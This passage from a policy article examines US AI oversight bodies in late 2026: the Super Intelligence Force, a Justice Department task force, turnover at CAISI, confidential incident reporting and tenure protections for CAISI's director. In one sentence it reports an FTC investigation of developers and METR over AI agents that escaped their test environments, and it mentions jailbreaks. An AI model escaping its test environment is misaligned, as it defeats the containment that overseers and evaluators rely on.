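| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Critical infrastructure |

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. In a September interview he called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause because other countries would continue. Kupor used to be the managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

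The White House has not released the Force's charter, but *The Wall Street Journal* and Politico saw a copy, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders.

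The Force has no statutory authority or budget of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can't fine developers or demand their documents. Its leaders can do much more through their main jobs, since Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and Michael's department buys their products. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. The Force could therefore make existing powers more effective by coordinating them, or make it harder for companies to tell which official they are dealing with.

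At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up the committees that Ferguson, Michael and Kupor lead. Michael's committee will create ways for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning carries no specific penalty. The charter reportedly suggests examining whether the law should require these reports, which Congress would have to decide.

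Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and has cited how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve deal with risk. Both agencies leave a lot to companies' own risk managers. But they can punish a firm whose controls fail, which gives them much more leverage in dialogue with companies than the Force has.

### Who will receive the Force's report

The Force must report to the president and his chief of staff within 120 days. Its report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the president's announcement, or on 12 February if they began with the first meeting.

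The White House chief of staff is one of the report's two recipients. Susie Wiles held that post when the president created the Force, but Stephen Miller replaced her on 9 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Miller is not obliged to agree with Wiles about the Force's purpose or to publish its findings.

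The Force may also last only the same 120 days, as the White House's account of its first meeting describes it as established for that period. The Accord's signatories have until 31 January to set minimum standards and will aim to hold their board meetings by then. Unless the president extends the Force, the officials who agreed those dates could have between one and twelve days to check the results before it expires.

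Members of Congress have criticised the Force. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional backing, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had heard nothing about it before the announcement. Their objections are partly about being left out, but Trahan is right that this president or a later one could abolish the Force without anyone's approval.

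When the president unveiled the Accord, he said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, the Hindustan Times reported. He did not name any members or explain how it would work. Five days later he announced the Force, whose reported members and outside participants total nine. The Force may be a version of that committee, but neither he nor the White House is known to have connected the two, and there is no sign of a separate committee.

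### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. It is separate from the department's earlier task force against state AI laws.

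Unlike Clayton's group, it belongs to a department that can bring criminal cases. But its purpose is to protect American AI from "bad actors", so it may have little to do with whether developers keep their safety promises. The announcement mentions corporate fraud, so prosecutors might bring a case against a developer that lied to investors about its safeguards, but it gives no sign that they plan to.

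Woodward also oversees the department's antitrust work and has invited frontier developers to discuss safety cooperation with him. Developers may speak less freely at such a meeting if the host also leads a group that investigates corporate fraud.

### What turnover does to testing

The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. For example, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once worked at OpenAI. If past work at an unpopular developer can end a career within days, some of the best candidates will not apply. Others may avoid working at that developer in case they later want a government job.

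Fall had no such problem, since he had spent his career in government research and at MITRE. He was well qualified to run a laboratory, but knowing where to look for dangerous abilities in a new model is a different skill. A director without that skill can rely on expert staff, though this works less well when the staff are leaving too and each new director has to learn the job from the beginning.

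Turnover also affects what companies are willing to share. Developers provide CAISI with versions of their models that lack safeguards, and they have to trust that the information will not reach a rival or appear in an unrelated dispute. Written confidentiality terms help, but a company still does not know who will run the centre next month or which White House officials will see the results.

The same problem is worse for incident reports. If Anthropic discovered a serious jailbreak, a cautious lawyer might advise it to tell the government as little as possible. Michael, whose committee is designing the warning system, negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Ferguson is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models after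 a tip about a jailbreak.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports for enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. CAISI could collect similar reports from AI developers because it is not a regulator, but developers would need a firm rule that it will not pass their reports to the FTC or the Pentagon.

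Competing companies also need to believe the testers are neutral. Google or OpenAI could reasonably have worried about a former Anthropic employee judging their models, and this is the best argument for replacing Burns. But the administration would need to apply the same standard to everyone. If past work at OpenAI is acceptable and past work at Anthropic is not, companies may conclude that the test is political loyalty, even if officials believe they are being cautious.

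It would be unfair to infer too much from one removal that nobody has officially explained. Nothing shows that CAISI has favoured any developer or altered a finding. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot check this, and suspicion is harder to disprove.

### The case for political control

Supporters of presidential control argue that people affected by a decision about frontier AI should be able to hold someone responsible for it. Delaying a model, for example, could cost an industry billions of dollars or leave a hospital without a useful tool. Voters who object can vote against the president's party, but they have no way to remove a testing expert with a protected job. An official whom the president cannot dismiss could also obstruct a policy that voters had chosen.

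CAISI is also at risk of capture, in which an agency begins to serve the industry it oversees. Many of its experts come from developers, some will return to them, and it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Kelly's move to Anthropic broke no known rule, but a sceptic could fairly ask whether officials with similar prospects will be tough on a future employer. A president who can dismiss the director can remove one who has become too close to the companies.

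A closer connection to the White House could also have a practical benefit, because officials there might listen to a director whom the president trusts. CAISI had little influence on the 2026 decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The argument from accountability holds only if voters can find out what officials knew and did. An administration that controls the testers and keeps their results secret avoids most of that accountability. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would prefer "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy for the public's benefit.

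Political control is also weak protection against capture by industry. Sacks and Kupor came from firms that invest in AI, and in May several technology leaders reportedly reached the president by telephone in less than a day. Under close presidential control, a company may need to persuade only one person, rather than the experts at an independent centre.

### Fixed terms and a statutory CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. A statute like that, or like the AI Security and Innovation Act, would protect the centre but not its director, unless Congress added a separate rule. Other federal agencies offer three models:

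| Model | Existing example | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with dismissal at any time | Commissioner of Labor Statistics, four years | Signals that the job should outlast a dispute | The president can ignore the signal |
| Fixed term, with reasons to Congress | Census Bureau director, five years | The president must explain a removal to Congress in writing 60 days beforehand | Congress may do nothing |
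| Dismissal only for specific failings | FTC commissioners, seven years | The director can challenge a political removal in court | The Supreme Court may not allow it |

The first model gives little protection against dismissal. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after her agency published weak employment figures and with more than two years left in her term. CAISI's director could be dismissed in the same way after an embarrassing test result.

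The third is the strongest in theory but carries the most legal risk. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal. Protection for CAISI's director would be easier to defend if CAISI only tested models and published results, since it would exercise little power over anyone. It would be harder to defend under the draft Great American AI Act, which would also have CAISI license private auditors. Congress may therefore have to choose between expanding CAISI's powers and protecting its director.

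The Census Bureau's rule seems the best of the three for CAISI. It respects the argument for political control by leaving the final decision with the president, but it requires him to give a reason and wait two months. That would have given Burns's critics and defenders enough time to discuss whether Burns should simply stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

A director's job security may matter less than a duty to publish. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results, even though the president can dismiss its head at will. Congress requires the government to give car buyers crash safety information, so an administrator can't quietly withhold it. If Congress required CAISI to publish summaries of its assessments, a president could still dismiss the director over a bad result, but the public would be able to read that result.
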